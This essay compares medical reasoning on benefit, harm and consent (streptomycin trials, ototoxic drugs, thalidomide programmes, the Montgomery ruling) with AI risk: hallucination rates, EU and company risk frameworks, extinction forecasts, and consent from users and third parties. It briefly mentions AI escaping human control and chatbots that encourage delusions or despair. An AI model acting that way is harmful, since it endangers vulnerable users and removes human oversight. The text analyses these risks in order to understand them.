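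Doctors at the time were divided. The 1948 report itself advised "a full measure of caution" because of resistance and damage to balance, according to *Unravelling the 'Tangled Web'* (2015), a history of tuberculosis treatment in Britain. In *Streptomycin*, Corner and Mason (1951) warned that resistant strains could endanger the rest of the community, a harm that is missed when benefit and harm are weighed for only one patient. In November 1949, the newspaper article *Drug Streptomycin* (Ashburton Guardian, 1949) reported a warning from the British Medical Journal that doctors might have to abandon the drug as too dangerous.

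Doctors kept using streptomycin because a second drug helped prevent resistance to it. In the Council's next trial, Kerantzas and Jacobs report, 70% of patients on streptomycin alone had resistant bacteria after 120 days, compared with at most 9% of those who also took para-aminosalicylic acid. Patients who risked their balance could now get a much greater benefit, because their improvement could last. A treatment that is barely worth its harm may become clearly worth it if doctors find a way to protect the benefit, even if the harm stays the same.

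### Why the control group mattered

Of the 55 patients given streptomycin, 51 (93%) survived six months. Without the 52 patients on bed rest for comparison, the investigators might well have credited the drug with nearly all of that survival. But 73% survived on bed rest alone, and *Unravelling the ‘Tangled Web’* quotes the report's remark on the "impressive clinical improvement" of some of those patients. The chance of benefit in the rule is the difference between the two groups, which nobody can observe by looking only at people who took the drug.

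A trial doesn't need a control group when the outcome without treatment is already known. The Council tested streptomycin against tuberculous meningitis in the same year without a control group, because almost every untreated patient died and so each survivor was evidence that the drug worked. Tuberculosis of the lungs varied too much for the drug to be judged this way, and so do most of the problems that people bring to an AI system.

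Rates from a trial also describe only the kind of people who took part. George Orwell, who was 44 and had chronic disease, would not have qualified for the streptomycin trial. According to the James Lind Library, he got the drug in 1948 through influential friends, and it gave him a rash and bleeding ulcers in his mouth and throat. His nails disintegrated and his hair began to fall out. He compared the treatment to "sinking the ship to get rid of the rats". His doctors stopped the drug after 50 days, although no patient in the trial had needed to stop. Nobody had measured how likely the drug was to help or harm a man like him. Average rates for an AI system's users have the same limitation when a user is suicidal or delusional.

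Another advantage of the trial was that the patients who risked losing their balance were also the ones whose lives the treatment might save. The doctors could ask whether treatment was good for each patient, without having to weigh some people's dizziness against other people's survival.

### Confident falsehoods and the missing benefit figure

Of the four AI cases, confident falsehoods come closest to having a side-effect rate, because testers can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers and count the errors. OpenAI did this with SimpleQA, a test of more than 4,000 short factual questions, when it presented *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%.

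Newer models have replaced both, but the figures show how to weigh benefit against harm. Per 100 questions, o4-mini gave 2 more right answers than the later model and 49 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 2/49, or about 4%, of the benefit from a right one. That might be true in a pub quiz, but it could hardly be true for someone asking how much of a medicine to give a child.

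The 75% and 26% figures are useful for comparing models, but much less useful for estimating how often a given user will be misled. SimpleQA uses questions that an earlier model tended to get wrong, which is somewhat like measuring deafness from gentamicin only in people with a genetic susceptibility. Many chatbots can also now look things up.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models guess partly because most tests reward it. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose giving the model a confidence threshold, *t*, and scoring a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer minus *t*/(1 − *t*). With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so the model should decline. At 95%, it is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5, so the model should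 answer.

This method applies the doctor's rule to a single reply, and it too requires somebody to decide how bad a false answer is. That decision sets *t*, and a value that suits trivia is wrong for drug doses. The method also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95% sure of claims that are true half the time will keep stating falsehoods under any scoring scheme.

The data on benefit are worse than the data on harm. Estimating *p* requires knowing how many more people per 100 reach a right decision with the model than similar people do with whatever they would otherwise have used. The 22% or 24% of correct answers doesn't measure this, because a user might have found the same answer with a search engine or by asking a pharmacist.

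In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants, chosen at random, used one of three chatbots, and the rest used their normal methods. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 35%, and they did no better than those using their normal methods.

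Those chatbots ran on models from 2024, and current ones may well do better with real people. The scenarios were also invented, so nobody's health was at stake. But the result shows why the bed-rest group was needed. Someone who knew only that the models scored 95% would have expected a large benefit, but in this experiment there was none to weigh against the false answers. A company that wants to argue that its chatbot's medical advice is worth the errors needs an experiment of this kind on the model it is selling, preferably one that tracks whether people recover.

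For companion chatbots, neither chance is known, and estimating *p* would require comparing users with lonely people who had no bot. For sexual deepfakes and models that find software vulnerabilities, the main difficulty is that much of the harm falls on people who get none of the benefit.

### Risk acceptance criteria

Regulators and AI companies mostly ask whether the risk is low enough, without trying to weigh it against the benefit. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which corresponds to *q* × *H*, the right-hand side of the doctor's rule. The definition does not include the benefit, which is on the left-hand side.

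The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, builds on that definition. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to look for other large-scale risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

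For each risk, the company writes down in advance how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. It normally does so by defining measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for improvements after release, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The company sets these criteria itself but has to justify them to the Commission's AI Office.

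These criteria do not include benefit. A company need not show that its model benefits anyone, and a large benefit does not make an unacceptable risk acceptable. Medicine differs on both points. A doctor would not prescribe a nearly harmless drug that did nothing, but oncologists do prescribe cisplatin, which a regulator who considered only hearing loss would never have approved.

Aviation offers a good precedent for leaving benefits out. US regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, whatever the passengers' reasons for travelling. A fixed limit makes sense when the harm is a rare disaster that can kill bystanders and everybody already agrees that the activity is worthwhile. The four risks in the Code are more like a plane crash than a side effect, so a fixed limit is probably right for them. It is less suited to everyday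 harms such as false answers, where the benefit is in doubt.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Once a model reaches a "High" level of capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. The company's leadership makes the decisions, including how much remaining risk to accept, on the advice of an internal group. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, provided this does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Like a clinical trial, this provision compares an action with what would happen without it, but OpenAI makes that comparison only for harm.

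Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 departs from this pattern by committing the company to consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release a model. It gives no method for measuring the benefits or weighing them against the risks, so an outsider cannot check whether Meta got the balance right, whereas in medicine a regulator can demand the trial data. A company that estimates the benefits of a model it earns revenue from has an obvious reason to overestimate them.

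### Risks without probabilities

The doctor's rule requires a number for *q*. Some people object that no such number exists for the gravest AI dangers. The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) distinguishes risk, where the odds can be worked out, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Deafness from gentamicin is a risk in Knight's sense, even though published rates vary widely. The possibility that a future AI system will escape human control and kill a great many people looks more like an uncertainty.

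In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that three ways of estimating a probability all fail to give a reliable figure for extinction caused by AI. Past frequencies don't help because AI has caused no extinctions. Astronomers can derive the probability of an asteroid impact from theory, but there is no such theory for AI. Experts can offer their judgement, but there is no good way to check how well they forecast unique catastrophes.

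*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting ordinary events, gave 0.38%. Multiplying these probabilities by the 8 billion people alive today gives 240 million expected deaths for the first estimate and 30 million for the second. The difference of 210 million deaths is larger than almost any benefit that could be weighed against the risk. These figures also cover AI as a whole over most of a century, so a decision about one model would require a guess at how much of the risk it adds.

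Proponents of such estimates can answer that anyone who releases a model is acting as if the risk were small enough, even if they name no probability, and that it may be better to say how small. This is a fair reason to use the estimates to expose disagreement, but not to calculate with them as if they were measured results like the 65% from the streptomycin trial. The Code of Practice allows companies to estimate risks in words as well as numbers, and it recognises a role for precaution where the science does not yet permit a full assessment.

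Doctors in 1947 faced unknown dangers too. Crofton notes that the patients on bed rest would at least avoid any unknown ill effects of streptomycin. The Council gave the drug to 55 people and watched them, without estimating the probability of such effects. Any disaster would have been limited to those 55. A small trial like this works if the harm appears during the trial and affects only the people in it. It could work for a chatbot that encourages delusions, but it offers much less protection against a model that helps somebody start an epidemic, because a single case could be catastrophic.

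A serious objection to this caution is that withholding a useful technology also kills people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which he likens to murder. The accusation is overblown, but the underlying point is correct, as the streptomycin trial illustrates. If the bed-rest patients had died at the same rate as the treated ones, about 4 of them would have died within six months instead of 14. Going without the drug therefore led to about ten more deaths, though the shortage was to blame and not the Council.

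Researchers can estimate the harm of delaying the release of some AI systems. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) modelled what would happen if self-driving cars went on sale when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were much safer. Under most of its assumptions, the earlier release saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Government counts of road deaths gave the model a baseline, but no similar count exists of deaths that a chatbot could have prevented.

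Delay also does a different kind of harm from catastrophe. People die while a medicine is delayed, but it can still help those who come later, whereas extinction is permanent. Bostrom (2003) drew an extreme conclusion from this in *Astronomical Waste*, that for someone who wants to maximise total well-being, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. But using that result requires knowing how much a given delay would cut the risk, and nobody can supply that probability either. Andreessen's side has the same problem, because the number of lives a future AI system would save is as much a guess as the number it would end.

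## Consent by patients, users and the public

In the 1948 streptomycin trial, the doctors judged how bad it was for a patient to lose their balance. Under informed consent, that judgement is made by the patient, who has to live with the injury.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent requires that the doctor disclose the relevant facts, that the patient understand them and have the mental capacity to decide, and that the decision be free of coercion. The patient can also withdraw consent, whereas someone who has agreed to sell a car must hand it over. A patient who agreed to six months of injections may therefore refuse the next one.

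### What a doctor must disclose

The UK Supreme Court set the British standard for disclosure in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which raised the chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth to 9–10%. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not mention this risk because she believed that most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

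The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk of the treatment, and of any reasonable alternative to it. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would. The court rejected the older rule, which largely let the medical profession decide which risks a patient should hear about.

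The court refused to name a percentage above which a risk becomes material. Whether a risk is material depends on how the injury would affect the patient's life, how much the benefit matters to them and what the alternatives are. Losing the highest pitches may matter little to one cancer patient but end the career of another who tunes pianos. The court also held that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform by collecting a signature on a form or reciting technical details the patient cannot follow.

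Critics of such a rule say that many patients would rather trust their doctor, and that a busy clinic has no time for long discussions. The court answered that patients may decline to hear about the risks, and that doctors who are hurried or poor at communicating are the ones who need a legal duty to stop and talk. It allowed two exceptions: a doctor may treat an unconscious patient who needs urgent help, and may withhold a risk if hearing about it would seriously damage the patient's health. Dr McLellan could not rely on the second exception, because it does not allow a doctor to withhold a risk to get the patient to make the choice the doctor prefers.

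### How far practice falls short

Nobody asked the patients in the streptomycin trial for consent, since the trial stayed confidential for all of its 15 months. Crofton recalls that the lack of any other effective treatment reassured the doctors about the ethics, as did the prestige of the committee's chairman, Sir Geoffrey Marshall, who had been one of Winston Churchill's doctors. The lack of an alternative is a good reason to offer someone a toxic drug, but neither consideration is a reason not to ask them. The patients on bed rest arguably benefited from the trial, since they got hospital beds ahead of other people and were to have streptomycin later if it worked. But the patients given streptomycin had not agreed to join an experiment that might damage their balance.

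Decades later, people with drug-resistant tuberculosis had very different experiences of consent, according to accounts collected by Reuter and colleagues. Philani Mvelase, in South Africa, did not know that the treatment could affect hearing, and blamed a noise in one ear on a neck wound. Mvelase had gone deaf in the other ear by the time doctors explained that the injections were the cause. In Lesotho, counsellors warned Mamello Evelyn Moilwa about hearing loss, and before the first dose Moilwa prayed to be spared it above all other side effects. Four months later, Moilwa woke to a strange noise and could not follow what a nurse was saying.

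Thabile Shabangu, also in South Africa, told hospital staff about hearing a buzzing and a sound like birds. The staff continued the injections and said the choice was between death and deafness. Shabangu lost all hearing in April 2015, and the birdlike sound has continued since.

Consent can be valid even when both options are terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with very unpleasant side effects. If the lack of a decent alternative made her consent involuntary, no doctor could give her the drug, which is absurd. So staff may ask a patient to choose between death and deafness if those are the only options. They may not have been the only options in Shabangu's case, because bedaquiline already existed, though few clinics could get it, and the benefit of the injections was unproven. *Montgomery* does not bind South African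 hospitals, but by its standard the staff should have mentioned any reasonable alternative, and the buzzing was a good reason to discuss the choice again.

Even at a rich hospital, many patients have no documented warning that cisplatin can damage their hearing. *Insight into the current practice of ototoxicity monitoring during cisplatin therapy* (Santucci, Garber and colleagues, 2021) reports that 51.7% of 379 adults given cisplatin at a university hospital in California between 2014 and 2017 had documented counselling about this risk. The rate was 84.4% for head and neck cancer and 36.2% for all other cancers, including 16.2% (12 of 74 patients) for gynaecological cancers. Some doctors may have given the warning without recording it, so the true rates could be higher. The gap between cancers probably arises because head and neck cancer is often treated by ear, nose and throat surgeons,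 who know what cisplatin does to the ear. Radiation adds to the danger for head and neck patients, but cisplatin can also damage the hearing of a woman with cervical cancer, who probably would not have had a documented warning at this hospital.

Newborns cannot consent, and sometimes there is no time to ask their parents. *Pharmacogenetics to Avoid Loss of Hearing (PALOH) trial* (McDermott, Mahood and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in introducing a test for m.1555A>G, the genetic variant that makes gentamicin especially dangerous to hearing. The test takes 26 minutes, and a sick baby should ideally get antibiotics within an hour of admission. An ethics committee therefore let two English hospitals make the test part of standard care. Parents could later keep their baby's data out of the study, but by then staff would already have tested the baby's DNA.

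Doctors can be justified in treating a patient who cannot consent. Parents usually decide for a baby. If there is no time to reach them, doctors act in the baby's best interests. In either case doctors owe the baby a duty of care, so the family can hold them to account for carelessness. When an adult is unconscious, doctors often speak of presumed consent. Some ethicists call this a fiction because the patient has agreed to nothing, but it makes sense as a claim about what the patient would have agreed to if they could.

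All of these substitutes depend on the treatment being for the patient's own good. A parent may accept a risk of deafness for a baby because the antibiotic may save that baby's life. Accepting the same risk for a stranger's benefit would be very different.

### AI users who accept the terms

An adult who signs up for a chatbot normally has the capacity to decide, and is free to use something else unless an employer requires the tool. Users can also stop at any time. In that respect they are better off than a patient on cisplatin, who can refuse further doses but cannot undo those already given.

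Disclosure and understanding are much weaker. Terms of service are long, and people accept them without anyone checking whether they have understood them, much like the consent form that the judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* thought inadequate. Many terms also let the company change the model whenever it likes. Accepting them is like a patient agreeing in advance to anything the doctor thinks appropriate, which bioethicists call general consent and usually disapprove of.

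A defender of release can reply that people buy almost everything this way. The law seldom makes shops confirm that customers have understood every relevant fact, and most customers would hate it if it did. Even in medicine, a nurse can take blood without a consent form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consent needs to be more thorough when an intervention is riskier or affects a person's life more deeply, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest or works unsupervised. By those criteria, tapping "I agree" is enough for a chatbot that drafts emails but not for a companion bot or for medical advice, where the stakes are higher and the company profits from continued use.

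The same source notes that a patient can validly consent to a drug whose side effects researchers have not yet discovered. That reasoning can excuse a company for not disclosing harms it could not have known about, but not for leaving out known harms. A company that left out a known harm because users would leave if they were told would be doing what Dr McLellan did.

A proper disclosure about confident falsehoods might be quite short. Users learn from a notice that the model can make mistakes that the risk exists, but not how often its answers on a given subject are wrong. A parent asking about a child's medicine would surely attach significance to the error rate, so it would be material by the court's test.

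If a company did give such warnings, users who ignored them might have no complaint, as an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests. In the example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, city officials have to remove hazardous waste, which will release harmful chemicals. They tell everyone to stay indoors and put up barriers, but one curious resident climbs over and damages her lungs. Most people think she has no claim against the city, because it gave her a real opportunity to avoid the harm. An adult who ignores a clear warning about a chatbot's legal advice is in a similar position. But the officials also needed to move the waste and took every reasonable precaution. A company that has no such need, or hasn't taken such precautions, cannot make up for that by issuing a warning.

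### Children and people in crisis

A 12-year-old who ticks a box agreeing to an AI system's terms has not given informed consent. A parent could consent on the child's behalf, but only if they know that the child is using the system and what it might do. Age limits and parental controls, if they work, may help ensure this.

Consent is harder to judge for adults in crisis, because someone may start using a chatbot while well and become delusional months later, partly through conversations with it. A doctor who noticed such a change in a patient would have to reconsider whether the earlier consent was still valid, but a chatbot user may have nobody watching who could do this.

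The advance directive is one medical practice that might transfer well to AI. In it, a person who is well states what should happen if they later lose the capacity to decide. An AI company could similarly ask new users whom to contact if they seem suicidal, and whether to cut off certain kinds of conversation. This would respect the user's choice, but many people would skip the questions, perhaps including those who most needed to answer them.

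Without a proxy or a directive, the remaining justification is the user's best interests. A defender might say that a chatbot is sometimes the only help available to someone in despair at three in the morning. That could justify a bot that calms the person down and gets them to a human, but not one that encourages the despair, just as an emergency lets a surgeon operate on an unconscious patient but not experiment on them. The company would also need evidence that the bot helps people in that state.

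### People who never use the system

A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake did not accept any terms, and nobody told her about the risk or gave her a chance to refuse it. The same is true of a patient whose medical records leak because a criminal used an AI model to find a flaw in the hospital's software. Neither has consented, and a clearer warning to users would not change that.

The best reply is that society routinely exposes people to risk without their consent. Changes to traffic rules can greatly alter the number of deaths, but as *Informed Consent* observes, nobody thinks each citizen must agree to them first. Power plants pollute the air of people who never voted for them. If individual consent were always necessary, roads and power plants would be as hard to justify as AI.

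This reply is right about individual consent, but it doesn't settle which risks people may impose on others. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer that question from historical data, and *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) describes and re-examines his work. Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits, and concluded that the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable.

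Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. Without that point, involuntary risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit. Doubling the benefit multiplies the accepted risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and 64 for involuntary ones. The ratio between the two curves changes with the benefit, and the curves cross at one point, so no fixed ratio such as 1,000 can be right. Otway and Cohen still thought it matters whether people can control or avoid a risk.

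Even a reliable ratio would show only what people have put up with, and they may have put up with a power plant because they could not stop it. In a 1970 letter from UCLA to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, Starr wrote that he had described the trade-offs society makes and had not tried to advocate any criteria. His work supports being stricter about risks to third parties than about risks to users, but it cannot establish how much stricter to be.

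The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. He asks when they do, and argues that it is not enough for total benefits to exceed total harms. Suppose that gas is leaking in a factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is vented, so anyone who only adds up harms must send him in. Hansson thinks that a rational person could refuse to send him.

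Requiring everyone's actual consent fails too, because any one person could veto another's car or coal fire. Nor can we require that each risk benefit the person exposed to it, since a stranger's driving does nothing for me. Hansson's solution is to allow exposing a person to a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, you and I each accept the risk from the other's driving, and we each live near a factory whose products the other buys. The system should also be fair, or it could leave some people barely better off while others took nearly all the gains.

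By this standard, releasing a model that finds software vulnerabilities might be acceptable even to people who never use it. Everyone depends on software, so if defenders use the model to repair flaws faster than criminals exploit them, hospital patients' records, for example, are safer on balance. Whether defenders are faster is a question of fact. A nudification app fails the standard because the women it depicts get nothing in return. Its maker might answer that they benefit from AI as a whole, and Hansson's rule is weak here because almost any risk passes if the "system" is broad enough. This answer can be tested by asking whether the same women would be better off with the rest of AI but without the app, and they plainly would.

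Contractualists, including Scanlon, ask whether nobody could reasonably reject a rule. Much depends on whether people may object based on their prospects beforehand (ex ante) or on how things turned out for them (ex post). Bob, for example, has enjoyed the benefits of cars all his life, and then a careful driver accidentally kills him. Ex post, he was worse off for living in a society that allows driving, though ex ante he faced a tiny risk in return for large and nearly certain benefits. Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon originally defended the ex post view. That view seems to forbid driving, and most contractualists have since moved to an ex ante view or a mixture of the two.

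*Contractualism and social risk: How to count the numbers without aggregating* (Frick 2015) belongs to this later debate. It addresses a problem for contractualists, who want the number of deaths to matter but do not want to add up small gains for many people until they outweigh one person's death. The ex ante view can meet both aims by considering each person's own odds. If one policy will kill five people in a million and another will kill one, and nobody knows who will die, each of the million has a personal reason to prefer the second.

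The method works less well when some people bear the risk and others get the benefit. The encyclopedia's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who avoids modern technology but lives under a flight path and is killed by debris from an aeroplane. He could have objected in advance, since flying offered him only danger. The best answer to Jeb is that he benefits from a wider principle, which lets people live as they choose even if this puts others at some small risk. The same answer can be given to somebody who avoids AI but is harmed by other people's use of it, provided the risk was small. It doesn't cover a woman targeted by a deepfake, because harm to her is almost certain.

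Whether a risk is acceptable can also depend on what is known about the person exposed to it. Before any genetic test, gentamicin is a reasonable risk for every baby with suspected sepsis. McDermott and colleagues report that about one baby in 500 carries the dangerous variant. Once a test has identified that baby, the low risk to the other 499 doesn't justify giving it gentamicin, especially as an equally effective antibiotic exists. Likewise, a company might defend a companion bot by its average effect on users, but that defence fails for a particular user once the company's own software has flagged them as suicidal.

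The comparison with traffic is therefore of limited use to defenders of release. Most people endangered by cars also benefit from them, each person's risk is small, and voters can replace the public authorities that make the rules. Drivers must have licences, and victims can usually sue careless drivers. The comparison holds where AI has such arrangements, but not where a company alone decides which risks strangers will face.

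### Public approval in place of individual consent

If individual consent is impossible, people can still decide together. The two English hospitals that tested newborns for the variant did this in a modest way. They set up a panel of parents and members of the public, some with experience of neonatal care or hearing loss, who read early drafts of the plan and discussed its contentious points. The panel could not consent for other parents, but it gave people like them some influence over what would happen. A company could set up a similar panel of former companion bot users and their families, but it would offer little protection if the company chose the members and could ignore their advice.

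The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition depends on the first, much as a patient's informed consent depends on disclosure, because nobody can inform the public about a risk that experts cannot yet describe.

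The statement does not define public buy-in or specify which public must give it. An opinion poll would be a poor measure, since people can answer without knowing the subject. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence over several weeks before they vote, would come closer to informed consent, at least for its members. But a superintelligence built in one country could endanger people in every other country, and no existing vote includes them all.

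A majority cannot consent for the minority the way a parent consents for a child. Requiring unanimity would bring back Hansson's stalemate, in which any one person can stop everybody else. A vote is better understood as a fair way to make decisions that bind people who disagree with them, as elections do. A majority that votes for delay also imposes that delay on people with incurable diseases, who never agreed to wait for the treatments a superintelligence might find.

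The public may be unable to reverse a vote to release an AI system, though it could reverse a vote for delay, and medical ethicists are wary of consent that nobody can take back. Participants in a trial may leave at any point, and some ethicists think they cannot waive that right even if they want to. Public approval would come closer to meeting this standard if people decided again before the release of each more capable system, with evidence that they could still shut down the last one.

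## Who gains and who is harmed

A man with testicular cancer who takes cisplatin may lose some of his hearing and may also live another forty years. Since he would experience both the harm and the benefit, he can compare them and decide. People usually think of medicine this way, but AI often works differently. The woman depicted in a sexual deepfake, for example, gets nothing from the app that made it. Medicine has exceptions too, including one of the most common uses of an ototoxic drug.

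### Gentamicin and resistant bacteria

British guidance recommends gentamicin with benzylpenicillin as the first choice for newborns who may have an infection. McDermott and colleagues note that this is not because the combination works better for the individual baby. A clinical expert told a committee of NICE, which issues the guidance, that antibiotics such as cefotaxime are equally effective and safer. Doctors limit their use of cefotaxime because using it widely breeds more resistant bacteria than using gentamicin does. A baby given gentamicin therefore faces a risk of deafness that another drug would have avoided, largely to protect future patients.

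Another expert told the committee that 10% to 12% of all babies receive antibiotics for a suspected infection, and that many of them turn out not to have one. Treating them all is still sensible, because nobody can tell in time which babies are infected, and missing an infection could be disastrous.

The arrangement has a good defence. Cefotaxime still works for the babies who need it because doctors gave earlier babies gentamicin, and a baby treated today may need an effective antibiotic at 40. Each child takes a small risk for the others and benefits when the others do the same. This is close to the fair system of shared risks that Hansson proposed for traffic and factories.

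Gentamicin has a much worse balance of benefit and risk for the roughly one baby in 500 who carries the m.1555A>G variant. About 90,000 babies enter neonatal intensive care in the UK each year, and McDermott and colleagues calculate that a rapid gene test could prevent about 180 cases of severe deafness among them. That number is 90,000 divided by 500, so it assumes every admitted baby would get gentamicin and every carrier would go deaf. The true number is probably lower. The NICE committee heard that the studies linking the variant to deafness may overstate the danger, and it thought ethical objections would rule out a better study.

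The committee also concluded that giving carriers a different antibiotic should not increase resistance, because few babies would switch as long as the test produced few false alarms. Doctors could therefore protect the babies most at risk with almost no harm to everyone else.

Reuter and colleagues rejected a similar argument about drug resistance, which specialists had used to keep bedaquiline from most tuberculosis patients. One can agree with Reuter and colleagues and still accept gentamicin for most newborns, because newborns face a far smaller risk of deafness than those patients and gentamicin treats their infection as well as the alternative would.

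### Thalidomide and restricted distribution

Thalidomide can harm someone other than the patient. If a woman takes it during pregnancy, her child may be born with severe malformations. Manufacturers withdrew it in the 1960s after many such births. Doctors later found that it helped with conditions that other treatments had not relieved. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in July 1998 for painful skin lesions caused by leprosy, and in May 2006 for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

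The approval allowed the manufacturer to supply thalidomide only through certified people under set conditions. Medical Algorithms, a reference site for doctors, lists the main rules of the original programme, S.T.E.P.S.: only trained, registered doctors could prescribe the drug, dispensing was tightly controlled, and patients qualified only if no other treatment was available. Zeldis, Williams and colleagues add that patients watched a video and received counselling about contraception. Women who could become pregnant had to agree to regular pregnancy tests, and all patients had to agree to complete a confidential survey about whether they were following the rules.

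Since 2007 the FDA has required similar programmes, called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS), for a range of dangerous drugs. For thalidomide and two related drugs, Mahesri, Sarpatwari and colleagues describe a schedule of two pregnancy tests before the first dose, weekly tests for the first month, and a test every two to four weeks after that.

These rules go further than informed consent. Even if a pregnant woman understands the danger and accepts it, the pharmacy will not give her thalidomide, because the child would bear the harm.

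The effectiveness of such programmes is harder to establish than their thoroughness. Slides published by MotherToBaby (2025), a service that advises on medicines in pregnancy, describe how the FDA evaluates them. An evaluator can count the leaflets sent out, the prescribers certified, the patients who know the risk, or the laboratory tests done before dispensing, but all of these counts could be high even if the programme failed. The number of fetuses exposed to the drug matters most, though a low number may not be due to the programme. Thalidomide is used to treat myeloma, which mostly affects older people, so few patients taking it could become pregnant under any rules.

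Isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes birth defects, is a harder test because many of its users are young women. Its US manufacturer began a pregnancy-prevention programme in 1988, and a stricter one followed in 2002. In 2006 a third, iPLEDGE, added a central registry that pharmacies must check before dispensing the drug. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) compared the last two programmes in a large Californian health system. It found about 3.1 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment under the 2002 programme and 2.7 under iPLEDGE, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study cannot show how many pregnancies the restrictions prevent in total, because all the women in it were subject to one of the two programmes.

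The FDA also does not apply the method consistently. Many cancer pills can harm a fetus, but only a few have such a programme.

### The treatment rule with other people in it

The doctor's rule, which compares the chance and size of a benefit (*p* × *B*) with those of an injury (*q* × *H*), covers only one patient. Suppose instead that *n* people use a product and *m* other people are affected by it. Each of the others has a chance *s* of a gain of size *G*, and a chance *r* of a harm of size *D*. The total is positive if

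*n* × (*p* × *B* − *q* × *H*) + *m* × (*s* × *G* − *r* × *D*) > 0

Compared with cefotaxime, gentamicin is slightly worse for the patient, because the two drugs cure equally often and gentamicin does more damage. It is better for other people, because they keep an antibiotic that works. Thalidomide does the opposite, since it helps the patient but may harm a child.

The longer rule has a problem that the shorter one lacked. A patient can judge how bad deafness would be for them compared with death, but no single person experiences both the relief of a myeloma patient and the life of a child born without arms. Somebody else therefore has to decide how to weigh *D* against *B*.

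A positive total can also hide a group that only loses. Suppose 1,000 people use an AI model and each gains 10 units of well-being. Another 200 people never use it, but each has a 5% chance of losing 500 units from other people's use of it.

| Group | People | Expected result per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | +10 | +10,000 |
| Non-users | 200 | −25 | −5,000 |
| Everyone | 1,200 | | +5,000 |

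The model satisfies the rule, but all 200 non-users would be better off without it, and about ten of them will actually lose 500.

Compensation could fix this. If each user paid 5 units into a fund, it would hold 5,000, enough to repay ten victims in full, and each user would still be 5 units ahead. Many economists count a policy as an improvement if the winners *could* repay the losers, even if they never do and the ten victims are left with their losses. Compensation also works only if money can make up for the loss, which is plausible for a drained bank account but not for a death.

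If each non-user had a veto, they would refuse unless they received at least 25 units. The users could afford to pay up to 50 each, so a deal is possible. But with 200 separate vetoes, the last person to agree could demand almost everything the users had left. If no payment could make the harm acceptable, the veto amounts to a ban.

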